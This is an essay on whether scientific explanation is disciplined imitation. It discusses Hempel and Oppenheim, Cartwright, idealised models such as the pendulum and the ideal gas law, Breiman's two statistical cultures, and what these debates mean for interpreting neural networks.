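# Is scientific explanation a form of mimicry? Interpretable models as a convenient fiction, and what follows for explaining AI systems

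## What explanation, model and interpretability mean

A scientific explanation answers a question about why something happens, such as why a gas expands when heated or why the dinosaurs died out. Explaining differs from describing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which can describe a species accurately without explaining how it develops or behaves. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what distinguishes explanation from description.

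Scientists explain largely by means of models, which are simpler than the things they represent and often false about them. Astronomers treat planets as perfect spheres, for example, and economists treat buyers as fully rational. If every scientific model is a simplified imitation, one possible view is that explaining is just a disciplined kind of imitation, and that the models people call understandable are the imitations that happen to suit human minds. The opposing view is that an explanation has to identify what really produces the thing explained. Neural networks, the programs behind current artificial intelligence, are a new test case for this old dispute because they imitate extremely well and nobody can fully explain how they do it.

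### Models, targets and idealisations

A model's target is the thing it represents. The target of the classical model of the solar system is the sun and its planets. The model omits the planets' colour and chemistry, which is not in itself a false description. But it also describes each planet as an ideal sphere with its mass spread symmetrically, which is false of every planet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, which uses this example, distinguishes omission from distortion. This report uses "idealisation" only for distortion, meaning a deliberate falsehood that makes a model usable.

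Some idealisations are easy to remove. A physicist who has modelled a skater on frictionless ice can add a little friction and see how much the predictions change. Idealisations like this can be treated as temporary conveniences on the way to a true description. The philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that others can't be removed without dismantling the whole model.

An astronomer can also predict a planet's position without any theory of gravity, by drawing a smooth curve through its recorded positions and extending it. The prediction may be very accurate, but the curve is mimicry because it reproduces the target's behaviour without describing how the target produces it. In Newton's model, the sun and planets have mass and pull on one another. The model describes a mechanism, meaning the target's parts, what they do and how their organisation produces the behaviour. Most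 people would say that Newton explained the orbit and the curve did not. The dispute is over whether that judgement marks a difference in kind or only a preference for the richer and more general imitation.

### Explanation as derivation from true laws

Modern discussion of explanation starts from an account that treats it as a form of logical argument. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises fast. The glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room inside, so the mercury sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does, and the column rises. This explanation combines particular conditions (a glass tube, partly full of mercury, in hot water) with general laws (how glass and mercury expand, how slowly glass conducts heat). Together,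 they logically imply that the mercury will drop and then rise.

In the general form of an explanation, conditions C₁, …, Cₖ and laws L₁, …, Lᵣ together entail E, the sentence that describes what happened. Hempel and Oppenheim call E the explanandum and the sentences that entail it the explanans. They set four requirements. E must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must contain general laws that the derivation needs. It must be testable by experiment or observation. Its sentences must be true.

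They considered weakening the last requirement so that the explanans need only be well supported by the evidence available at the time, but rejected this for a good reason. Suppose a well-supported theory accounts for some event and later evidence refutes the theory. Under the weaker requirement, the account was a correct explanation until the theory was refuted. It is more natural to say that it was never correct, although people once had good grounds to think it was.

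On this account, explanation and prediction have the same logical form. Deriving an event from laws and conditions explains it if it has already happened and predicts it if it has not. Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served to predict what it explains. "The car overturned because a tyre burst" is therefore not fully adequate, since many cars with burst tyres stay upright. This makes explanation similar to successful imitation, except that an explanation must also use true laws.

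Even so, a derivation can meet all four requirements without being an explanation. One can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of light, and that seems to explain the shadow. But one can also derive the pole's height from the length of the shadow, the angle of the sun and the same laws, and nobody thinks that the shadow explains the pole's height. Many philosophers concluded that an explanation has to cite causes, and that a valid derivation from true laws is not enough.

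Philosophers call an account of explanation factive if it requires explanations to be true. Under a strict factive account, a derivation that assumes a perfectly spherical planet or a frictionless surface explains nothing, which rules out much of physics. Defenders of the requirement, such as Michael Strevens, reply that the false parts of a good model concern only things that make no difference to the outcome. Nancy Cartwright gives up the requirement and holds that a model can explain without being true.

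### Neural networks and black boxes

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers. Its basic unit, a loose imitation of a nerve cell, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. Engineers arrange these units in layers. The first layer takes in the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The hidden layers in between process the data, and the last layer produces a prediction. A network with many layers is called deep.

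A training procedure, rather than a person, sets a neural network's weights. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz 2024) describes the usual one, supervised learning. The makers collect pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), such as photographs of animals and their correct names. The network computes some function F from photographs to names, which is useless at first. The training procedure measures how far the predictions are from the correct names and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce that distance. The makers then test the network on pairs they held back. Language models train in a similar way, with the next word of an existing text as the label. In its basic form, training rewards only the reproduction of the data, so if a network ends up with anything that deserves to be called an explanation, it got there by learning to mimic the data.

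Researchers call such a network a black box, which can mislead, because its makers can open it and print out every number. A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and one output has 1,101,000 weights, and is tiny by current standards. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) notes that there is an obvious sense in which people already know all the low-level causal facts about such a network. People still lack an account they can follow. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022) describes two obstacles. First, the calculation is too long for anyone to work through in a reasonable time. Second, even a very patient reader could not easily match the activity of the units to features that people recognise in the data, such as an ear or a tail.

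A formula might predict the price of a flat as 50,000 plus 3,000 for each square metre, minus 10,000 for each kilometre to the nearest station. It gives 270,000 for a flat of 80 square metres at two kilometres. The formula is the whole explanation of that prediction; Räz makes the same point about linear models with few variables. A decision tree is about as easy to follow. It consists of yes-or-no questions (is the flat larger than 70 square metres? is it within a kilometre of a station?), and each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. Interpretable models are models whose workings a person can follow directly in this way.

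A model's size affects its interpretability at least as much as its type does. Beisbart and Räz limit their claim that people can understand how decision trees reach their predictions to small trees, and most readers could not follow a formula with 10,000 terms either. So whether a model is interpretable depends partly on who is reading it. Räz argues that an explanation must be both based on fact and understandable to people, and that these requirements conflict. The full history of a network's output, including all the training data and every weight, would be entirely factual but impossible to take in. Shortening it enough for people to understand usually means distorting it. Many explanations of networks are post hoc, which means that a separate method produces them after training. Some of these methods fit a simpler surrogate model to the network's outputs.

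### Two questions about one network

People can ask two questions about a neural network that classifies photographs of moles as harmless or as melanomas. One is whether the network helps to explain melanoma, and the other is why it classified a particular photograph as a melanoma. Räz describes the first as understanding *with* a model and the second as understanding *of* a model. The complaint that a neural network explains nothing can refer to either, and people who discuss it often shift from one meaning to the other.

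The answers can differ. Suppose researchers traced every step inside the network and found that it was responding to pen marks doctors had made beside suspicious moles. They would have explained the network without learning anything about melanoma. Emily Sullivan, whose argument Beisbart and Räz review, makes the more controversial claim that a poorly understood network can still improve scientists' understanding of melanoma, provided they have good evidence for how the network relates to the disease.

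When the question is about the network itself, the network becomes the target, and any explanation of it is another model, with its own omissions and perhaps idealisations. The dispute about imitation therefore arises again, under much better experimental conditions. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and alter every variable inside a network with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy.

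### Three grades of match

A model can match its target at three grades: it can produce the same outputs, respond the same way to interventions, or have the same inner parts. Separating these grades helps when asking how closely a model must match its target before it explains anything, as two small programs that sort numbers illustrate.

Both programs move numbers from a pile to a tray. The selection program finds the smallest number left in the pile, puts it at the end of the tray, and repeats this until the pile is empty. The insertion program takes the numbers in the order they come and puts each in its proper place among those already in the tray. In this example, both programs start with the list 4, 1, 3.

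| | Selection | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Tray after step 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Tray after step 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Tray after step 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 |
| Final tray if someone changes the number in it to 9 after step 1 | 9, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 9 |

The programs produce the same output for every list, so someone who saw only the lists going in and coming out could never tell them apart. Cognitive scientists face this problem because they propose programs as theories of human thought and cannot read the program in a person's head. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that where rival programs produce the same behaviour, any evidence for one over the other has to bear indirectly on the states between input and output. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn took the main evidence of this kind to be relative complexity, roughly how much more work one task takes than another. On a list of 100 numbers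 already in order, the selection program makes 4,950 comparisons, while an insertion program that checks the large end of the tray first makes 99, so timing the programs could distinguish them.

The last row of the table shows a more direct test, which is to change the number in the tray. This is an intervention, because it alters one part of the system and leaves everything else to run as before. Geiger and colleagues define interventions exactly, using causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that fixes the variable's value from the values of the others. An intervention on a variable X replaces X's mechanism with a constant. The two programs produce the same outputs without intervention, but after the same intervention the selection program delivers a list out of order and the insertion program delivers a sorted one, because only the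 insertion program compares new numbers with what is in the tray.

To compare a simple algorithm with a neural network in this way, researchers pair the algorithm's variables with parts of the network. They then intervene on both members of a pair and check whether the outputs change in the same way. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the share of paired interventions with equivalent effects measures how good the match is. The match can be partial, and it holds only for the paired parts.

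A third sorting program shows that limit. It works like the selection program, except that it finds the smallest number by a knockout tournament. The selection program instead scans the pile from left to right and keeps a note of the smallest number so far. The two programs respond identically to any change made to the tray or the pile between steps. But the tournament program keeps no such note, so an intervention on the note has no counterpart in it. The programs match under intervention at the level of whole steps but differ in their inner parts. Someone who thinks that explaining is imitating could be content with matching outputs. Someone who thinks that explaining means finding causes would ask for a match under intervention, and someone who wants the mechanism would also ask for matching parts, at least down to some level of detail.

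Trained networks show the same differences without anyone designing them in. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to sort lists that mostly had 16 different whole numbers. The copies differed only in their random starting weights, and all of them reached perfect accuracy. Each had two attention layers, the parts of a transformer that draw in information from other positions in the list. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some copies still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the others fell to about zero. In one set of 100 copies, 26 needed both layers. Slightly increasing the scale of the second layer's starting weights made all 100 need both.

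The outputs also matched over a narrower range of inputs than it had seemed. Copies that needed both layers sorted much longer lists almost perfectly, but copies that used one layer failed on them. The one-layer copies even failed on short lists of consecutive numbers, such as 41 to 56 in shuffled order. Random lists of 16 numbers almost never look like that, so the ordinary accuracy score had missed the fault, but close numbers are common in longer lists drawn from the same range. A claim that two models give the same outputs therefore always applies to some range of inputs, which is worth specifying.

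Gatmiry and colleagues then ran a finer test on the copies that needed both layers. They removed the second attention layer again and looked only at the steps where the next number was exactly one higher than the last. Most of these copies still got such steps right and a minority did not, so even networks that had all failed the coarser test divided the computation between their layers differently.

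## The view that every explanation is an approximate model

Newton's model of the solar system can be seen as an imitation, richer than a curve through the planets' past positions but the same in kind. The mimicry thesis extends this view to every explanation. It holds that explaining something means building a simpler thing that behaves enough like it. The philosophers who have come closest to the thesis do not put it in those words, and most stop well short of it. The best argument for it comes from Nancy Cartwright's *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), which starts from fundamental physics, where the thesis looks least plausible.

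### Laws that explain without being true

Hempel and Oppenheim required the laws in an explanation to be true. Cartwright objects that the laws physicists use in explanations are false. Her best-known example uses Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law. Newton's law gives the attraction between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r as Gm₁m₂/r². Coulomb's law gives the force between two bodies with charges q₁ and q₂ at that distance as kq₁q₂/r², which is repulsive if the charges have the same sign. G and k are constants.

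Suppose two one-kilogram metal balls have their centres one metre apart, and each carries a positive charge of 86 trillionths of a coulomb. Newton's law gives a pull of about 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons and Coulomb's law gives a push of the same size, so the total force between the balls is roughly zero. If each law is a statement about the total force between two bodies, both laws are false for these balls. I chose the charges to make the forces cancel, but neither law alone gives the right total force for any pair of charged bodies with mass.

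The obvious repair is to say that two bodies attract each other with a force of Gm₁m₂/r² *if no force other than gravity is acting*. Philosophers call this condition a ceteris paribus clause, usually translated as "other things being equal". Cartwright prefers "other things being right" in *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much*, one of the essays in the book. The qualified law is true, but it no longer covers charged bodies, and very few real things are subject to gravity alone. Cartwright writes in the next essay that when laws are "amended to be true", they "lose their fundamental, explanatory force".

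Most physicists would reply that each law gives one component of the force and that the components add up. In 1983 Cartwright answered that only the total force is real, and that the components exist only in the physicist's calculation. This is the least convincing step in the argument. If someone drains the charge from the balls, they start to move toward each other just as Newton's law predicts, which is hard to understand if gravity was contributing nothing before. By 1994 she had softened her position, writing that a force "tries" to produce its usual acceleration even when other causes are at work, and that it succeeds in contributing a component.

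Her other main example, Snell's law, doesn't depend on adding forces. The law relates the angle θ₁ at which light strikes the boundary between two materials to the angle θ₂ at which it continues: sin θ₁/sin θ₂ = n₂/n₁, where n₁ and n₂ measure how much each material slows light. The optics textbook that Cartwright used introduces the law on page 21 without qualification. Some 500 pages later, it adds that the law holds only for materials whose optical properties are the same in every direction. In other materials, which Cartwright says are the majority, light generally splits into two rays. Physicists still use the unqualified law to explain refraction in materials that nearly meet the condition. The corrected law can't justify this, because it doesn't apply to those materials.

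A defender of Hempel and Oppenheim can say that such an explanation is shorthand for a full version, which would cite an exact law that nobody has found yet. The simple law is a guess at what that exact law will look like. Cartwright replies that there may be no exact law to find, since "God may have written just a few laws and grown tired." She adds that even if there is one, an unknown law can't justify the explanations people give now.

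She supports the second answer with an example from her garden. She planted camellias in composted manure that was still warm. Camellias like rich soil but their roots cannot stand heat, so she did not know what to expect. When many died, she knew that the heat had killed them. Yet no law implies that camellias in hot, rich soil die, and some thrive. Even if the most anyone could ever predict was that 62% of camellias in those conditions die and 38% survive, a gardener would still need to learn from some other source that the heat explains the deaths and the rich soil explains the survivals.

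Critics who used the flagpole example thought that Hempel and Oppenheim's view, which philosophers call the covering-law account, counts too many things as explanations. *How The Laws Of Physics Don't Even Fib* (1986) notes that Cartwright thinks it counts too few, because science would have hardly any explanations if they all needed true laws that cover the case.

### Explaining with a simulacrum

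According to Cartwright, the laws are false of real bodies but true of the objects in models. She calls such a model a simulacrum, something that has the appearance of a thing without its substance. On her account, we explain a phenomenon by constructing a model that brings it under a theory, and then deriving within the model a regularity close to the observed one. Some of the model's properties also belong to the real system, while others are "properties of convenience", which the physicist adds so that the mathematics will apply.

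Physicists build new models from parts they already know. Cartwright (1994), in *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws*, describes how students of quantum mechanics learn the right equation for each of a few standard systems, such as a particle in free motion, and later combine these to model real situations.

In classical mechanics, every student's stock includes the pendulum. Suppose a lead weight hangs from a metre of thread. The textbook model replaces the weight with a single point of mass m, and the thread with a line of length L that has no mass and cannot stretch. It leaves out the air. When the thread makes an angle θ with the vertical, gravity pulls the point back along its arc with a force of mg sin θ, where g is the acceleration of a freely falling body, 9.81 metres per second squared. Newton's second law then gives

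θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ,

where θ″ is the angular acceleration. No simple formula solves this equation, so the textbook replaces sin θ with θ itself, measured in radians. The new equation describes a regular swing with a period of

T = 2π√(L/g),

which comes to 2.006 seconds for a one-metre pendulum.

Luo and Chua (2026) point out in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that replacing sin θ with θ is exact only at an angle of zero. At 5 degrees θ is about 0.13% larger than sin θ, and at 60 degrees it is 21% larger. The pull towards the middle is therefore too strong in the model, and the weight swings back too soon.

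| Angle of release | Period from the formula | Period without the small-angle assumption | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 2.006 s | 2.007 s | 0.05% too short |
| 20° | 2.006 s | 2.021 s | 0.8% too short |
| 60° | 2.006 s | 2.153 s | 7% too short |

Physics teachers still present the formula as the explanation of the pendulum's period. It shows why the weight's mass makes no difference (m cancels out) and why a thread four times as long doubles the period. On a strict factive account this derivation explains nothing, but on Cartwright's account it is an ordinary explanation.

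However, the pendulum model does more than reproduce past periods. If someone lengthens the thread or takes the pendulum to the moon, the formula gives the new period. So the model matches the real pendulum under interventions on length, mass and gravity, which is a closer match than identical outputs alone. It fails under an intervention on the angle of release. The formula omits that angle, implying that it has no effect, but releasing the weight from 60 degrees instead of 5 makes each swing take about 7% longer. A model can be false in several places and still correctly show what depends on what, within a certain range.

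### Other accounts that put fit or fiction before truth

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that science aims at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories that are right about everything observable. On his view, scientists can accept a theory of electrons while remaining undecided about whether electrons exist, as long as they believe the theory is empirically adequate. He also denied that a theory's power to explain is a reason to think it true. He saw an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and thought that the asker's interests determine which answers are relevant.

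He illustrated this with a variant of the flagpole example. A man builds a tower on the spot where he killed a woman he loved. He makes it exactly tall enough that each evening its shadow reaches the terrace where he first told her he loved her. If someone asks why the tower is that height, we can answer by citing the shadow. Critics reply that this explanation is still causal, because the builder's wish explains the height and came before the tower. I think they are right about the story, but it does show that the flagpole example relies on unstated background assumptions.

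Van Fraassen comes nearer to the mimicry thesis than Cartwright does, because he asks only that a scientific theory fit everything observable. To be empirically adequate in this sense, a theory must be right about every observable event, past and future, recorded or not, and a curve fitted to last year's data gives no assurance of that. The small-angle formula also fails this standard, since anyone with a stopwatch can observe that it is wrong at 60 degrees. Van Fraassen also holds that an explanation must answer the question someone asked, so fit alone is not enough.

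Roman Frigg and James Nguyen instead ask how a model can represent anything when it describes objects that do not exist. They treat models as fictions, using the philosopher Kendall Walton's account of fiction. In one of Walton's examples, children agree that every tree stump in a wood counts as a bear. If a stump stands behind a bush where no child has looked, then in the game there is a bear there, and the children can discover it. Similarly, a physicist stipulates a point mass on a weightless thread and then discovers what period of swing follows.

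Conclusions drawn in the game are about the game, so the physicist needs a further step to reach the real pendulum. Frigg and Nguyen compare this step to using the key of a map, which turns a distance on paper into a distance on the ground. A key for the pendulum might turn "2.006 seconds" in the model into "within a thousandth of a second or so of 2.006, for swings of up to 5 degrees" in the laboratory. That claim is about a real object and can be true. Brandelet, in *Can fiction and veritism go hand in hand?*, argues on these grounds that a fictional model can yield true explanations. Such a model gives scientists what-if claims about how the real object would behave if its length or mass were different.

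Brandelet also describes a difficulty with the fiction view. *War and Peace* contains many accurate details about the Napoleonic wars, but a reader who knows nothing else about the period has just as much reason to believe in the romance between Pierre and Natasha. Similarly, nothing in the pendulum model shows that its period applies to real pendulums but its weightless thread does not. The fiction view describes how people use models, but separating models that explain from models that don't requires a criterion from outside the view.

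Catherine Elgin goes further in defending the false parts. In *True Enough* (2017) she calls good idealisations "felicitous falsehoods" and argues that they help people understand because they depart from the truth. She rejects the idea that science merely tolerates them until it finds something more accurate. She explains how they work through exemplification. A paint card has a size, a weight and a colour, but a shop uses it as a sample of the colour only. Similarly, a frictionless, weightless pendulum displays the link between length and period that other influences partly hide in real pendulums.

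Catherine Elgin does not think that any useful falsehood will do. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), she sorts the acceptable ones by how they relate to the facts. Some models are accurate to within a small margin, and others are accurate apart from a few outliers. Snell's law, which she also uses as an example, is accurate only in a minority of cases, but scientists care about those cases in particular. Still other models are roughly true of a whole population but of none of its members, such as economic models of a market with perfectly rational buyers. Each kind of model has to be right about something in its target. Will Fleisher has since applied this kind of defence to simplified explanations of AI systems.

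### Whether the false parts do any explaining

Mehmet Elgin (not Catherine Elgin) and Elliott Sober replied to Cartwright's claim that a properly qualified law covers almost nothing. One such law is "if gravity is the only force on a body near the ground, it accelerates at 9.81 metres per second squared". Most logicians would accept that this implies "if a body near the ground does not accelerate at that rate, gravity is not the only force on it", which applies to every falling leaf. So an idealised law can be about real things even if nothing ever meets its ideal condition.

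This does not rescue the covering-law account, and Elgin and Sober do not claim that it does. Many laws of physics let us infer a system's later state from its earlier one. Reversing such a law lets us infer the earlier state from the later one, but later states do not cause earlier ones. Elgin and Sober therefore agree with Cartwright that idealised laws of this kind cannot explain causally by covering the case. They propose instead that an idealisation in a causal model is harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the predicted effect, and that a model with harmless idealisations can explain.

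Whether an idealisation is harmless then depends on how much error matters. At 5 degrees the small-angle formula is out by 0.05%, which nobody would notice in a classroom. But if a clockmaker used it to design a pendulum with a 5-degree swing, the clock would lose about 41 seconds a day. The clockmaker can choose how much error to tolerate but not how large the formula's error is, which illustrates Luo and Chua's general point that a standard can depend on purpose without being arbitrary.

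In a 1985 paper aimed partly at Cartwright, Ernan McMullin proposed testing whether an idealisation is harmless by correcting it and seeing what happens. For the pendulum, this means adding back terms that the small-angle assumption dropped. The first correction multiplies the period by 1 + θ₀²/16, where θ₀ is the release angle in radians. At 60 degrees this raises the period from 2.006 to 2.144 seconds. The next term brings it to 2.152, and the third to 2.153, which is correct to the nearest thousandth. Allowing for the air or the weight of the thread takes more physics, but the procedure is similar.

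McMullin's main example was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, in which an electron circles a stationary nucleus like a planet. Bohr used Newtonian mechanics for the electron, although it moves fast enough for relativity to matter. Luo and Chua recount that Arnold Sommerfeld added the relativistic correction a few years later. The improved model accounted for the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, small splittings in its lines that Bohr's model did not account for.

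McMullin takes this pattern as evidence that the original model had captured something real about the atom. If the model only mimicked the atom's behaviour, we would have no particular reason to expect that making a false assumption truer would improve its predictions. Adding terms to an arbitrary curve also improves its fit, but someone has to choose them by looking at the data, whereas Sommerfeld took his correction from relativity, which physicists had developed for other reasons. I find this a strong argument against the mimicry thesis, but successful correction cannot show that every part of a model is real, since physicists later gave up Bohr's orbits altogether.

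Sullivan and Khalifa (2019) argue in *Idealizations and Understanding* that the false part of a successful model contributes only convenience. Their first case is the ideal gas law, PV = NkT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas of N particles (k is a constant). Physicists can derive it quickly by falsely assuming that the particles never interact. Michael Strevens and others say that this assumption helps people understand gases because it signals that interactions make no difference.

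But physicists can also reach the law without the false assumption. A longer derivation leads to the equation

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …,

in which B depends on interactions between pairs of particles, C on interactions among three, and so on. When a gas is hot and thin, V is large for the number of particles in it, so all the terms after the 1 become tiny and the ideal gas law is left. The longer derivation yields the same insight, that interactions hardly matter in these conditions, and it does so from premises that are close to true. The false assumption saved work and drew attention to the right thing. If the extra terms had not become tiny, it would have drawn attention to something untrue. The pendulum formula does exactly this at 60 degrees, where it presents the angle of release as irrelevant.

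Sullivan and Khalifa make the same reply to Catherine Elgin. A model that exemplifies a feature makes it easy to notice, they argue, but prejudices and illusions are easy to notice too. Nor is a false belief valuable just because it leads someone to a true one. They imagine people who grasp that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only because they believe that gas particles are conscious beings who have banished Einstein. The belief leads them to a truth, but nobody would call it a contribution to physics. Sullivan and Khalifa claim only that the existing examples can all be read their way, which puts the burden of proof on those who think falsehoods contribute more than that reading allows.

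In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik argues that an explanation has to produce understanding in somebody, and that more accuracy can get in the way. Biologists use game theory to explain why cooperation evolves, and they assume that a strategy spreads in proportion to its success. Real inheritance is more complicated. A model with the actual genetics of one species would describe that species better, but it would no longer show the pattern that cooperating bacteria share with cooperating governments. She also notes that scientists keep using the ideal gas law where they could use something more accurate, which would be odd if they valued idealisations only as steps towards the truth.

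I think Potochnik's example shows that the false assumption does more than simplify the calculations, since it also picks out a pattern that the detailed model obscures. It is less clear that the assumption explains because it is false. If bacteria and governments do share the pattern, then it is true that they share it, and that truth seems to provide the explanation. Potochnik recognises that her opponents can reply in this way, by saying that the explanation is true of the pattern rather than of the individual case. She thinks it is more illuminating to emphasise what scientists gain by departing from the truth. By then the two sides agree on most of the facts, including that explanations must meet some standard of accuracy.

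A more serious problem for Sullivan and Khalifa is that the gas and the pendulum are unusually easy cases, because one can point to the terms that the false assumption removed. Collin Rice, in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, argues that many of the best scientific models do not divide into true parts that explain and false parts that don't. He says the assumptions in these models work only in combination, and some distort features that make a difference to the outcome. In *Deidealization* (2019), Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan make the related objection to McMullin that scientists rarely start with a full description and then simplify it, so they usually have no list of simplifications to reverse.

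Luo and Chua accept much of this but argue that scientists have other ways to check a model. The first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and they contained singularities, where the curvature of space becomes infinite. Physicists suspected for years that the singularities came from that assumption, but the equations were too difficult for anyone to relax the assumption gradually. Then Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved, using different mathematics, that singularities of a related kind arise under much more general conditions. Nobody had corrected the symmetrical models, but physicists now had good reason to trust them on this point. This kind of check supports only one conclusion drawn from a model, and the rest of the model remains as doubtful as before.

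### Cartwright's realism about causes

The mimicry thesis holds that the models scientists explain with are false in places, and that a model need only resemble its target's behaviour to explain it. Almost everyone in this debate accepts the first claim. Cartwright rejects the second for a large class of explanations, although her title makes her sound like a supporter of it.

Even in 1983 she was a realist about causes and about entities such as electrons, but she doubted the fundamental laws. She held that an explanation that cites a cause succeeds only if the cause exists and did what the explanation attributes to it. Her explanation of the camellias' deaths, for example, contains no simulacrum and no property of convenience, and it is wrong if something other than the heat killed them. So she thinks explaining means building a likeness when physicists fit a phenomenon into an abstract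 theory, but not when someone identifies what killed a plant. Philosophers who think that an explanation must describe a mechanism agree with her that causes have to be real.

Eleven years later Cartwright wrote that she had been "deluded about the enemy". Her real opponent was fundamentalism, the belief that the laws of physics hold everywhere and govern everything, though readers had taken her book as an attack on realism. She borrowed an example from the philosopher Otto Neurath, of a thousand-dollar bill carried by the wind across a square in Vienna. No physicist can predict where it will land. A fundamentalist is sure that mechanics determines the spot and that the calculation is just too hard. Cartwright asks what evidence supports this. The successes of mechanics come mostly from situations that fit its models, often because engineers designed them to, as with aeroplanes. Those successes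 show that mechanics is true where its models apply, but not how widely they apply.

Most physicists would answer that the wind consists of particles, which push on the banknote like any others. Cartwright calls this begging the question until someone has a model of the wind that gives the right motion. That seems too strict to me, since physicists have good evidence about how air molecules behave in many other settings. Either way, the dispute is about how widely the laws hold. By 1994 she granted that mechanics is "literally true" of the motions its models can represent, which is more than the mimicry thesis allows for any model.

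## The claim that interpretable models are only a human convenience

Scientists who have several models of the same target usually prefer one they can understand. The second half of the mimicry thesis holds that the models people call interpretable are simply those that suit human habits and limits, and that they represent reality no more faithfully than accurate models nobody can understand. The claim looks most plausible where a model nobody can understand predicts better than an interpretable one. Statisticians were arguing about such cases before philosophers were.

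### Two cultures of statistics

*Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) divides statisticians into two cultures. Both think of nature as a box that turns inputs, such as a patient's test results, into outputs, such as death or survival. Statisticians in the data modelling culture, about 98% of the profession by Breiman's estimate, assume that a fairly simple formula describes the inside of the box. They fit the formula's weights to the data and read off which inputs matter. Those in the algorithmic culture treat the inside of the box as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts well. Breiman, who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, sided with the algorithmic culture.

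Breiman complained that conclusions drawn from a formula are about the formula, and hold for nature only if the formula imitates nature well. Often many formulas imitate it about equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five inputs from 30, and many of the resulting formulas usually fit within 1% of the best one while making different inputs look important. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses tell very different stories about one incident.

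His best example uses the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 inputs per patient. He compared logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees by majority vote.

| Method | Patients misclassified |
|---|---|
| Assume that everyone survives | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression, all 19 inputs | 17.4% |
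| Logistic regression, inputs 7 and 11 only | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression, input 12 only | 15.7% |
| Random forest, all 19 inputs | 12.3% |
| Random forest, input 12 or input 17 only | 14.3% |

The regression weights made inputs 7 and 11 look most important, yet a regression on those two did worse than assuming that everyone survives. To find out which inputs the forest relied on, Breiman shuffled each input's values among the patients and counted how many more mistakes the forest made. Shuffling input 12 or 17 added the most mistakes. The two are so highly correlated that either can replace the other, and input 12 by itself gave a better regression than all 19 inputs together. The full regression and the full forest differ by only about eight patients, so the exact percentages mean little, but anyone who trusted the readable weights would still have looked at the wrong measurements.

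Breiman concluded that simplicity and accuracy conflict in prediction, although *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) argues that the conflict generally disappears when the data are noisy. "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information," Breiman wrote, and he wanted statisticians to build the most accurate model first and then use it to learn how the inputs and outputs are related. He did not conclude that scientists should stop asking about mechanisms.

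### Naked prediction

In *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism* (2018), the statistician Giles Hooker and the philosopher Cliff Hooker ask whether science needs anything except prediction. They call a prediction "naked" if it is just a number, with no interpretation in terms of what exists. A curve fitted to a planet's past positions gives naked predictions, and so does a network trained on those positions. Hooker and Hooker stress that such a network contains no picture of the solar system at all, neither a rival one nor a blurred one that better data would sharpen.

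This challenges realism, the view that successful science describes what the world really contains, including things nobody can observe. Van Fraassen would keep the theory of electrons and leave open whether they exist, but Hooker and Hooker consider whether scientists could do without the theory. Given enough data, scientists can make naked predictions, which don't rely on a theory, even about systems too complicated for any existing theory. Hooker and Hooker hold that these predictions then become as accurate as any model's, which makes prediction seem more central to science than theory. They compare the issue to an old dispute in psychology between Wilhelm Wundt, who wanted to describe the inner structure of minds, and B. F. Skinner, who wanted only the patterns that link stimuli to responses.

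People still have to decide what to predict and which measurements to use, and they may bring in a theory when they do. Hooker and Hooker acknowledge this and mention the idea of avoiding it by using every possible kind of data at once. They then require anything else that science might aim at to add something valuable that prediction does not already provide.

### What interpretable models add to prediction

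Simplicity is an obvious possible reason to prefer interpretable models, but Hooker and Hooker call the comparison a draw. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, while a network that predicted orbits equally well might have thousands of weights. But Occam's razor, the principle that one should not assume more than necessary, also applies to what a theory says exists. The network is simpler in that respect because it assumes nothing beyond the measurements.

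Hooker and Hooker reach the same verdict on risk. A theorist risks being wrong about what exists, while someone who only predicts does not. But a network may be too small or lack an input that matters, and without a theory nobody knows which input that might be. The only safeguard is to give every possible input to an algorithm of unlimited capacity. Hooker and Hooker doubt that even this would work but leave the question open.

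Interpretable models also seem more efficient, because a physicist who knows what force holds our solar system together can apply that knowledge unchanged to the planets of another star. Hooker and Hooker answer that predicting those planets' behavior requires only the relation between inputs and outputs there. They provisionally conclude that the preference for interpretable detail is "an affectation or cultural habit that does no independent work".

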